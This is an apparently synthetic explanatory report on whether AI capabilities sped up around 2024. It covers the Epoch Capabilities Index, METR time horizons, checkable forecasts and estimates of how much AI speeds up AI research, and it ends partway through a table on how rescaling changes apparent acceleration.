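# Did AI capabilities go through a phase transition in 2024, and how forecasters test such a claim

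## What changed in AI around 2024, and what "phase transition" can mean

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's large-scale behavior as a condition such as temperature varies smoothly. For example, water turns to ice as it cools through 0°C. People who write about AI use the term more loosely, for any sudden change in what AI systems can do or how fast they improve. The year 2024 is a common candidate. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic released language models (programs that produce text and code in response to written requests) that scored well above the best models of 2023. OpenAI also introduced a new kind of model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

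Forecasters have also tried to determine from data whether the pace of progress changed along with the models. The best-known result comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. On its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability estimated from many tests, the best available score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after.

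### Models, benchmarks and training

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. To draw a trend, forecasters need a stricter definition, so they usually keep only the models that beat every earlier release on a chosen measure. These models, ordered by release date, make up the frontier series.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as fifteen problems from a mathematics competition. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the score can barely rise, and Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. A graph that covers 2022 to 2026 therefore has to combine many benchmarks, which is the purpose of the ECI. Its units are arbitrary and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score means little by itself, so the comparisons that matter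 are how far apart two models are and how long the frontier took to get from one to the other.

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous quantity of text from the fragments before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the same errors slightly less likely. For several years, progress came largely from more pretraining. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the recipe from 2019 to 2023 as "take the same architecture, train a bigger version on more data".

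Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks comes after pretraining. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (by comparing the final answer with a known answer, or by running the code against tests), and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that passed. Nobody has to write out a model solution, but the method needs tasks with answers that a machine can check. Mathematics and programming have many such tasks, while the quality of an essay or a business decision is much harder to grade automatically. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment, improvements in capability increasingly come from "post-training", the work that developers do on a model after its initial training.

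### From GPT-4 to o3

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and it then led the index for roughly a year. Epoch AI found that the longest lead by a later model, OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 at the end of February 2024 by a third of a point. Epoch AI published the following scores using data from September 2026. It re-estimates them as new results come in, so a model's score can differ by a point or two between editions.

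| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
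| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

The frontier gained 0.3 points in the fifty weeks after GPT-4, then 16 points in the next ten months. Part of this contrast comes from GPT-4 itself, which The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls "a genuine outlier at launch". A model that far ahead of its time makes the following year look slow and the year after that look fast. Other companies spent 2023 catching up (Anthropic's Claude 2, released that July, scored 119.5), but the frontier score can stay flat while the models below it improve.

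People at the time did see a lull. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in June 2024 that the field had shown nothing "more than marginal improvements in the year+ since GPT-4". Lovely withdrew that judgment half a year later in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, published in The Obsolete Newsletter, mainly because of the models that had followed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in the same month as Lovely's remark and, as Goldman (2024) noted in *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, only a month after GPT-4o. Anthropic reported that the new model solved 64% of the problems on Anthropic's own internal test of fixing bugs and adding features to real software, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Willison (2024), an independent developer, also wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on the day of release that it was probably the best model available, at twice the speed of Opus and a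 fifth of the price. Like earlier models, it did not write out long reasoning before answering.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train them to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, warned that they were "not as simple as the next step up from GPT-4o", since the better reasoning came with major trade-offs in cost and performance. The largest gains were in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition for American high-school students, while the full o1, which OpenAI released in December, solved 74%. The preview version did less well. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* reports a score of 31% on a mock version of the exam, compared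 with 6% for GPT-4o and 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Outside mathematics, o1-preview's results were more mixed. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, Epoch AI lists o1-preview at 10% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 18%. OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural-language tasks. So the size of the September step depends heavily on which tasks are measured.

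OpenAI announced the next model, o3, on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize, a foundation that maintains puzzles chosen to be easy for people and hard for AI, had tested it beforehand. Scores on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. These scores call for some caution, because OpenAI had trained the tested system on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version. Dating o3 by its announcement also puts one of the largest gains in 2024, while the table above puts it in the following spring.

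### Four things the phrase can mean

Someone who calls this a phase transition might mean any of four patterns. The table below illustrates them with invented half-yearly readings of an index like the ECI. Any abrupt change comes after the fourth reading. The last column goes with the steady index beside it and shows the percentage of some type of work that people would hand over to AI.

| Reading | Level jump | Slope change | Steepening curve | Steady index | Work handed over |
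|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | 104 | 103 | 104 | 1 |
| 3 | 108 | 108 | 107 | 108 | 5 |
| 4 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 27 |
| 5 | 126 | 120 | 118 | 116 | 73 |
| 6 | 130 | 128 | 125 | 120 | 95 |
| 7 | 134 | 136 | 133 | 124 | 99 |
| 8 | 138 | 144 | 142 | 128 | 100 |

In a **level jump**, capability rises once by an unusual amount and then grows at its old rate. On a graph, the line breaks and continues higher up with the same slope. In the table, the index gains 4 points each half-year except once, when it gains 14. ARC Prize was describing this sort of event when it called o3 a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". A single result cannot establish a level jump, because the definition includes the growth rate afterwards. If later models improve faster than before, the growth rate has changed too. Every frontier series moves in steps anyway, because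 companies release finished models on particular days. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on the AIME improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning compute and with more time to think, but outsiders saw a few points from those curves all at once.

In a **slope change**, the graph bends but its level doesn't jump. The date of the bend is the breakpoint. The invented index gains 4 points per half-year up to the fourth reading and 8 after that, which is close to the pattern Epoch AI reported for the real index. A slope change is easy to miss at first. One reading after the bend, the index is only 4 points above the old line, which a single good model could explain. After four readings, the gap is 16 points.

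In a **steepening curve**, the rate of growth rises gradually, with no sudden change at any date. The half-yearly gains in the table are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the index equals 100 + 2.5*t* + 0.5*t*², where *t* counts half-years from the first reading. If this is what happened, 2024 is only when people noticed. This pattern is the hardest to tell from a slope change, because the two columns in the table never differ by more than 3 points, while the 90% interval around GPT-4's real score is more than 9 points wide.

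**Threshold in usefulness.** Capability rises steadily, but what people can do with it changes suddenly. The steady index in the table gains 4 points every half-year. Suppose a kind of work becomes worth delegating at around 114 points, and the share delegated follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(index − 114)/2)). Then the share rises from 5% to 95% in three half-years, even though the index keeps rising at the same rate.

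Chess is the usual example of steady progress that leads to a sudden change relative to humans. ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andy Jones, who recalls that computers gained about 50 points a year on Elo, the rating scale of chess, for forty years. Around 2000, he says, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. "Progress in chess was steady," Jones writes. "Equivalence to humans was sudden." His point holds, although a change that large would take longer than ten years at that rate. Under the standard Elo formula, a 500-point gain centered on parity would lower the grandmaster's expected score from about 81% to 19%, while a drop from 90% to 10% would take about 760 points, or fifteen years.

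The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports a more recent case from programming. Karpathy did about 80% of his coding by hand in November 2025 and left 80% to AI agents in December. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month and set off a phase change in software engineering. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the lead on the ECI on 11 December 2025, scored 155.1, almost exactly the 155.0 that Epoch AI's straight-line trend for reasoning models gives for that day. One programmer's habits are weak evidence, and an index of many benchmarks could miss a change confined to long coding jobs. The two observations are compatible, but someone who knew only the first might easily conclude that AI progress had sped up.

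The patterns can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that a level jump combined with a steeper slope, both arriving with reasoning models, best fit three of its four measures. On any one measure, though, several steepening curves fit nearly as well. Physicists have stricter tests for a phase transition, which a bend in a trend line does not necessarily meet.

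The question is which of the four, if any, happened around 2024. The answer matters most to anyone extrapolating the trend. If the invented series continues for five years after the last reading, with each rule unchanged, the steady index reaches 168, the level jump 178, the slope change 224 and the steepening curve 287.

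## Turning an impression into a claim that can be checked

People argued about the pace of AI from conflicting impressions well before anyone fitted a trend line to 2024. In June 2024, Lovely complained that progress was marginal and predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, predicted that 2024 would end with seven to ten models at GPT-4's level and "no massive advance". The Obsolete Newsletter reported that, the day after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, The New York Times, Wired, The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg carried headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing down.

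By early 2025, Lovely thought progress was continuing and "maybe even accelerating". GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, but o3 came only about three and a half months after its predecessor. Release dates are weak evidence, because companies choose when to release a model and what to call it. Lovely also pointed to SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, where the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

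The two camps were partly talking about different things. Lovely allowed that one way of building models might be stalling while another took over, so "hitting a wall" could be true of pretraining but not of AI as a whole. Other disagreements could not be settled. Marcus later scored the 2024 forecast as right on all seven points, although o1 and o3 had appeared by then, and "no massive advance" is too vague to determine whether those models count.

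### What a checkable claim has to specify

To test a claim about pace, a forecaster needs a quantity, a comparison period, a size of change, a date by which the change must appear, and a result that would count against the claim.

Even a numerical forecast can remain unsettled if its wording leaves unclear what is being measured. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that a forecast of AI writing 90% of code was "absolutely true", then narrowed the claim to many teams. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the forecast had not come true and that the answer depends heavily on which code is included. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that staff merged into the company's codebase, but the company's leaders estimate the share at 90% or more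 if scripts and experimental code are included.

An estimate of acceleration can depend more on the comparison period than on the data. On Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 21 points a year from there to o3, which looks like a sevenfold speedup. But Epoch AI's two fitted trends differ by less than a factor of two. Much of the discrepancy is probably due to starting the comparison at GPT-4, an outlier.

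A bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, shows how to set a threshold and a deadline. They listed ten tasks, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. But the bet only tests whether AI reaches a certain level of capability, which could happen without any change in the pace of progress.

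Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" in terms of pace, with two conditions that Cotra (2026) sets out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the change must be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to more computing power or other inputs. Because of the second condition, critics could show the claim is false even if the pace has doubled. People could still disagree about what counts as "sustained" or "plausibly" attributable.

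Forecasters could rewrite Lovely's suspicion of early 2025 in the same way, for example as a prediction that the best ECI score will rise by at least 12 points a year from January 2025 to the end of 2026, compared with 8 points a year before April 2024. A lower rate would count against the prediction, and so would one large jump followed by a return to 8 points a year.

### Todd's five indicators

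Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, then announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview two months later. "It feels like an acceleration," the writer Benjamin Todd wrote in the spring of 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* To check this impression, he reviewed benchmarks, company revenue, the productivity of AI researchers and the price of computing power, then listed five things to watch over the next three months.

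| Indicator | If the earlier trend holds | If progress has sped up |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% reliability | Clearly below 6 hours | About 6 hours, or six months of progress in two |
| The next one or two big releases on the ECI | On trend | Above trend |
| Anthropic's revenue | Growth slows toward OpenAI's 3–4x a year | Growth stays near 10x a year |
| Better estimates of how much AI helps AI researchers | No figure given | No figure given |
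| Price of renting AI chips | Falls again, by about 30% a year | Keeps rising, after a 30% increase in four months |

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, developed the measure.

The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. But the combined growth rate can rise even when no company's own rate does, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. For example, if one company has 90% of revenue and grows 3.5x a year while the other has 10% and grows 10x, their combined revenue grows about 4.2x, 5.1x and 6.6x in successive years. To avoid this problem, Todd worded the revenue indicator to ask what would happen to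 Anthropic's own growth rate once the company could no longer gain by taking market share.

Todd's five indicators are better than an impression because several of them could have provided evidence against an acceleration within months. But the list is incomplete, since it does not specify how far above trend a result must be to count, and chip prices could rise simply because coding tools became popular. Todd also gave no rule for combining the indicators, so if three were positive and two negative, the verdict would be a matter of judgment.

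### Defining a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast, published a pilot survey on whether automated AI research could triple the pace of progress. In ordinary language, this meant that AI would improve every year by as much as it had in the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. The survey needed a stricter definition with a unit of progress, so METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* uses effective compute.

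The growth in effective compute from an older model to a newer one is the factor by which developers would have to increase computation to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model used twice as much computation, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

The survey then asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew by a factor of *g* in each of those six years, it grew by *g*⁶ in total, and matching that in two years would require growth of *g*³ a year. This is a threefold acceleration in the sense that the slope on a logarithmic graph triples. If *g* were 10, a hypothetical value, effective compute would have to grow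 1,000-fold a year, not 30-fold.

Even this wording has two weaknesses. First, someone has to judge when two very different models perform equally well. Measuring how accurately they predict text would miss gains from reasoning models, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who compare the models' economic value. Second, the ordinary-language version uses a baseline of roughly 2022 to 2025, while the formal question uses 2018 to 2024. If progress sped up in 2024, the ordinary-language version is harder to satisfy.

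Eight people with AI expertise gave a median probability of 20%. Ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting, gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. But METR found signs in the written explanations that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. These different readings may explain part of the gap between 20% and 8%.

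### Felt speed and measured speed

Many impressions of faster progress come from people who feel that AI has made them faster at work. METR tested that feeling in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

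METR began a second trial that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the original group now took 18% less time when they could use AI, and that the newcomers took 4% less. The estimate had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, partly because the experiment became harder to run as the tools improved. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which are the tasks that would show the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once struggled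 to record their time.

Finishing tasks faster is also different from getting more valuable work done. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project doesn't need one. METR was able to check the public work of two respondents who gave some of the highest answers, and it judged that both had overstated their gains.

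### From fourfold productivity to 1.2 times the progress

The same problems affect the best-known figure from inside an AI company. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower".

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put it much lower, at about 1.55, which Todd rounds to 1.6. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the quantity as serial labor acceleration. This is the *X* at which a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up to have every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, *X* times as fast. An employee who would need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI might gain much less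 than a fourfold speedup, because many of those tasks wouldn't have been worth doing without it. Todd adds that METR's trial is a reason to expect exaggeration. Greenblatt describes 1.55 as a low-confidence guess, and no formula derives it from the figure of 4.

The next discount is for computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas and don't get more of by working faster. Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of AI research is labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays the same, multiplying labor by 1.55 multiplies research speed by 1.55^0.55, or about 1.27.

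The speedup in overall AI progress is smaller still, because Greenblatt estimates that only about two thirds of progress comes from research on algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly speed up. Overall progress is then about 1.18 times as fast (2/3 × 1.27 + 1/3), which rounds to Todd's 1.2. Amodei had given a similar figure in February, a total speedup of 15% to 20%.

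The table applies the same formula to three estimates of labor acceleration.

| Source of the estimate | Labor | Research on algorithms | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff poll, taken literally | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Greenblatt | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The exponents are uncertain too. Greenblatt considers a labor exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the bottom-right figure between 1.09 and 1.24.

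Anthropic also concluded, in its safety assessment of Mythos Preview, that progress had sped up by less than 2x. It had followed up early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that each was smaller than staff first believed, or different. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40x, about ten times what it had observed. However, Greenblatt's formula gives a requirement of about 5.3x, and Anthropic has not published the modeling behind its own estimate.

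Kwa's higher estimate is based on output rather than opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about 8 times as much code per person per day as before coding agents. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83. The result barely changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding even more for them to produce eight times as much.

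The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for a factor of 1.83, and assuming AI helps less with high-stakes code, lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settled on about 2.5 but noted that others at METR disagree. So 1.2 was a reasonable estimate for April, at the cautious end.

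Newer evidence suggests faster progress. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports its central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, the faster period that followed the apparent break of 2024. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x with other companies' models included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

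If so, AI assistance alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Working backward through Greenblatt's formula gives a labor acceleration of about 4. Perhaps AI tools improved a great deal between spring and autumn, or perhaps the formula discounts labor too heavily. METR's estimate could also be too high, and readers can't fully check it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

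Anthropic's two-part threshold did at least make the result usable. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the result that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### The case for keeping expert impressions

People can notice a change before benchmarks measure it. New benchmarks take time to build and may cover only tasks that are easy to grade. Anthropic had few tests hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's capabilities precisely, but its staff could still notice how the model affected their work. Greenblatt rejects the 4x figure but considers careful surveys of employees one of the best available ways to measure uplift, especially for models that the public can't use.

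Lovely's two judgments show both the risk and the value of impressions. In June 2024, Lovely complained of a lull that had just ended, according to Epoch AI's later analysis, which dated the faster trend from April 2024. But Lovely suspected an acceleration by early 2025, well before the statistical results appeared.

A steady bias matters less when the question is about a change of pace. If people always report twice the true gain, the ratio between one year's answer and the next is still correct. But the bias may not be steady, because people may misjudge an agent that works alone for an hour differently from a tool that completes single lines of code.

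One way to check an impression of change is to ask the same people the same question repeatedly. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. Respondents gave all three answers in 2026, so the first relies on memory. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare the forecast of 2.5 with what they report in March 2027.

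## Choosing a scale on which a change of pace can be seen

To test whether AI progress sped up in 2024, a forecaster needs a measure that covers several years on either side. Single benchmarks saturate too soon. For example, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI to address this problem. A benchmark is just as uninformative while it is too hard. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

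Raw scores are also misleading between these extremes. Suppose capability grows by the same amount every half-year, and scores on a benchmark follow the usual S-shaped curve: 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. The half-yearly gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Someone who saw only half of this series would report an acceleration if it was the first half and a slowdown if it was the second.

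The two scales in common use avoid this problem. The ECI combines many benchmarks, while METR's time horizon uses one collection of tasks that take people from a second to more than a day.

### How the ECI is built

The ECI relies on one equation:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The equation comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who took different exams. On a benchmark with α = 0.2 and *D* = 145, a model at 145 has an expected score of 50%. A model at 150 has an expected score of σ(0.2 × 5) = σ(1) = 73%, and a model at 140 should score 27%.

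Slopes vary a lot. Epoch AI puts ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, at the same difficulty, but gives ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. With a slope of 0.21, the famous rise on ARC-AGI from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% corresponds to about 19 ECI points, which is close to the 18-point gap on the index between GPT-4o and the version of o3 that OpenAI later released.

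Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.2. A 2022 model scores 50% on the old test, a 2024 model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one, and a 2026 model scores 73% on the new one. The old test places the 2024 model 10 points above the 2022 model on the common scale. On the new test, the 2024 model is 5 points below the test's difficulty level and the 2026 model is 5 points above it, so the 2026 model is 10 points above the 2024 model and 20 points above the 2022 model.

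Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' capabilities, searching for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left release dates and training compute out of the calculation, so it doesn't assume steady growth or a break.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. The predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI sets the zero point and the unit by fixing the capability scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A claim of acceleration depends on the ratio between two growth rates, which this choice doesn't affect.

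A single number also hides differences between kinds of skill. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, while on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, they did worse. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the result, sometimes for trivial reasons. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much.

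In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the equation. The original method produced one best estimate per model, with error bars showing how far the estimate could move before the overall fit became 5% worse. The new method, described in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI now publishes the mean and a 90% interval for each model. According to Barry, the new intervals are better justified and allow direct comparisons between two models. The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it rates only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

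The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes such scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that this choice affects the index. This may be because, with a slope of 0.2 in the equation, a score of 99% implies a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 35 points. A model's other scores limit the effect, but perfect scores usually come from strong models, so the choice could matter most near the frontier.

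### How the time horizon is built

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started with 170 tasks from three sets. SWAA has 66 single-step tasks that take up to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven AI research tasks that take eight hours each.

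METR first timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted this curve:

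chance of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

This is the ECI equation with a different measure of difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR uses ln *t*, the logarithm of the time people needed. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. If β is 0.8, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon falls to 21 minutes.

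Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207 for 50% horizons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. In a note for METR on the method's limitations (2026), Kwa points out that improvement on the hardest tasks could lower a model's 80% horizon by flattening the fitted curve.

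Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic axis. On that axis, a constant doubling time is a straight line and a change of pace is a bend. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the line more than any single horizon. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope would change much less.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the task suite, with 73 new tasks and changes to many old ones.

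| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

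METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 197-day figure includes their old horizons. The new tasks did not change the long-run trend but made its recent part steeper. After the start of 2024, horizons grew about 1.8 times as fast as over the whole period under version 1.0, and about 2.2 times as fast under version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Both versions indicate faster recent growth, but how much faster depends partly on the choice of tasks.

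### What a change of units can and cannot do

A more basic objection is that neither scale has natural units of capability. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the spacing between models depends on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve, and a different S-shaped curve might fit about as well and space the models differently.

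The time horizon has a natural unit, hours, but there is no particular reason to think that capability is proportional to hours. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, about 12. That step was larger in hours than all earlier progress combined, but it was about one and a quarter of the roughly 14 doublings since GPT-2. The ECI is closer to counting doublings. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth on the index is exponential growth in hours.

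Changing the scale preserves some claims about pace but not others. Let *y* be a model's score on an existing scale and *z* = *g*(*y*) its score on some better scale, where *g* is smooth and always increasing. By the chain rule, the growth rate of *z* is *g*′(*y*) times the growth rate of *y*. At a breakpoint, the slope changes but *y* doesn't jump, so *g*′(*y*) multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same number. If the slope doubled on the old scale, it also doubled on the new one. A jump from *a* to *b* becomes a jump from *g*(*a*) to *g*(*b*). Its size may change, but it can't disappear, because *g* is always increasing.

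Gentle curvature, however, depends on the scale. The curvature of *z* is *g*′(*y*)*y*″ + *g*″(*y*)(*y*′)², and a suitable choice of *g* can make this positive, negative or zero. For example, the steepening curve among the invented series at the start of the report becomes a straight line if we replace each index value with √(6.25 + 2(index − 100)). The table compares the effect of this formula on three of the series by listing the gain from each half-yearly reading to the next.

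| Readings | Steepening curve | Slope change | Level jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.13 |
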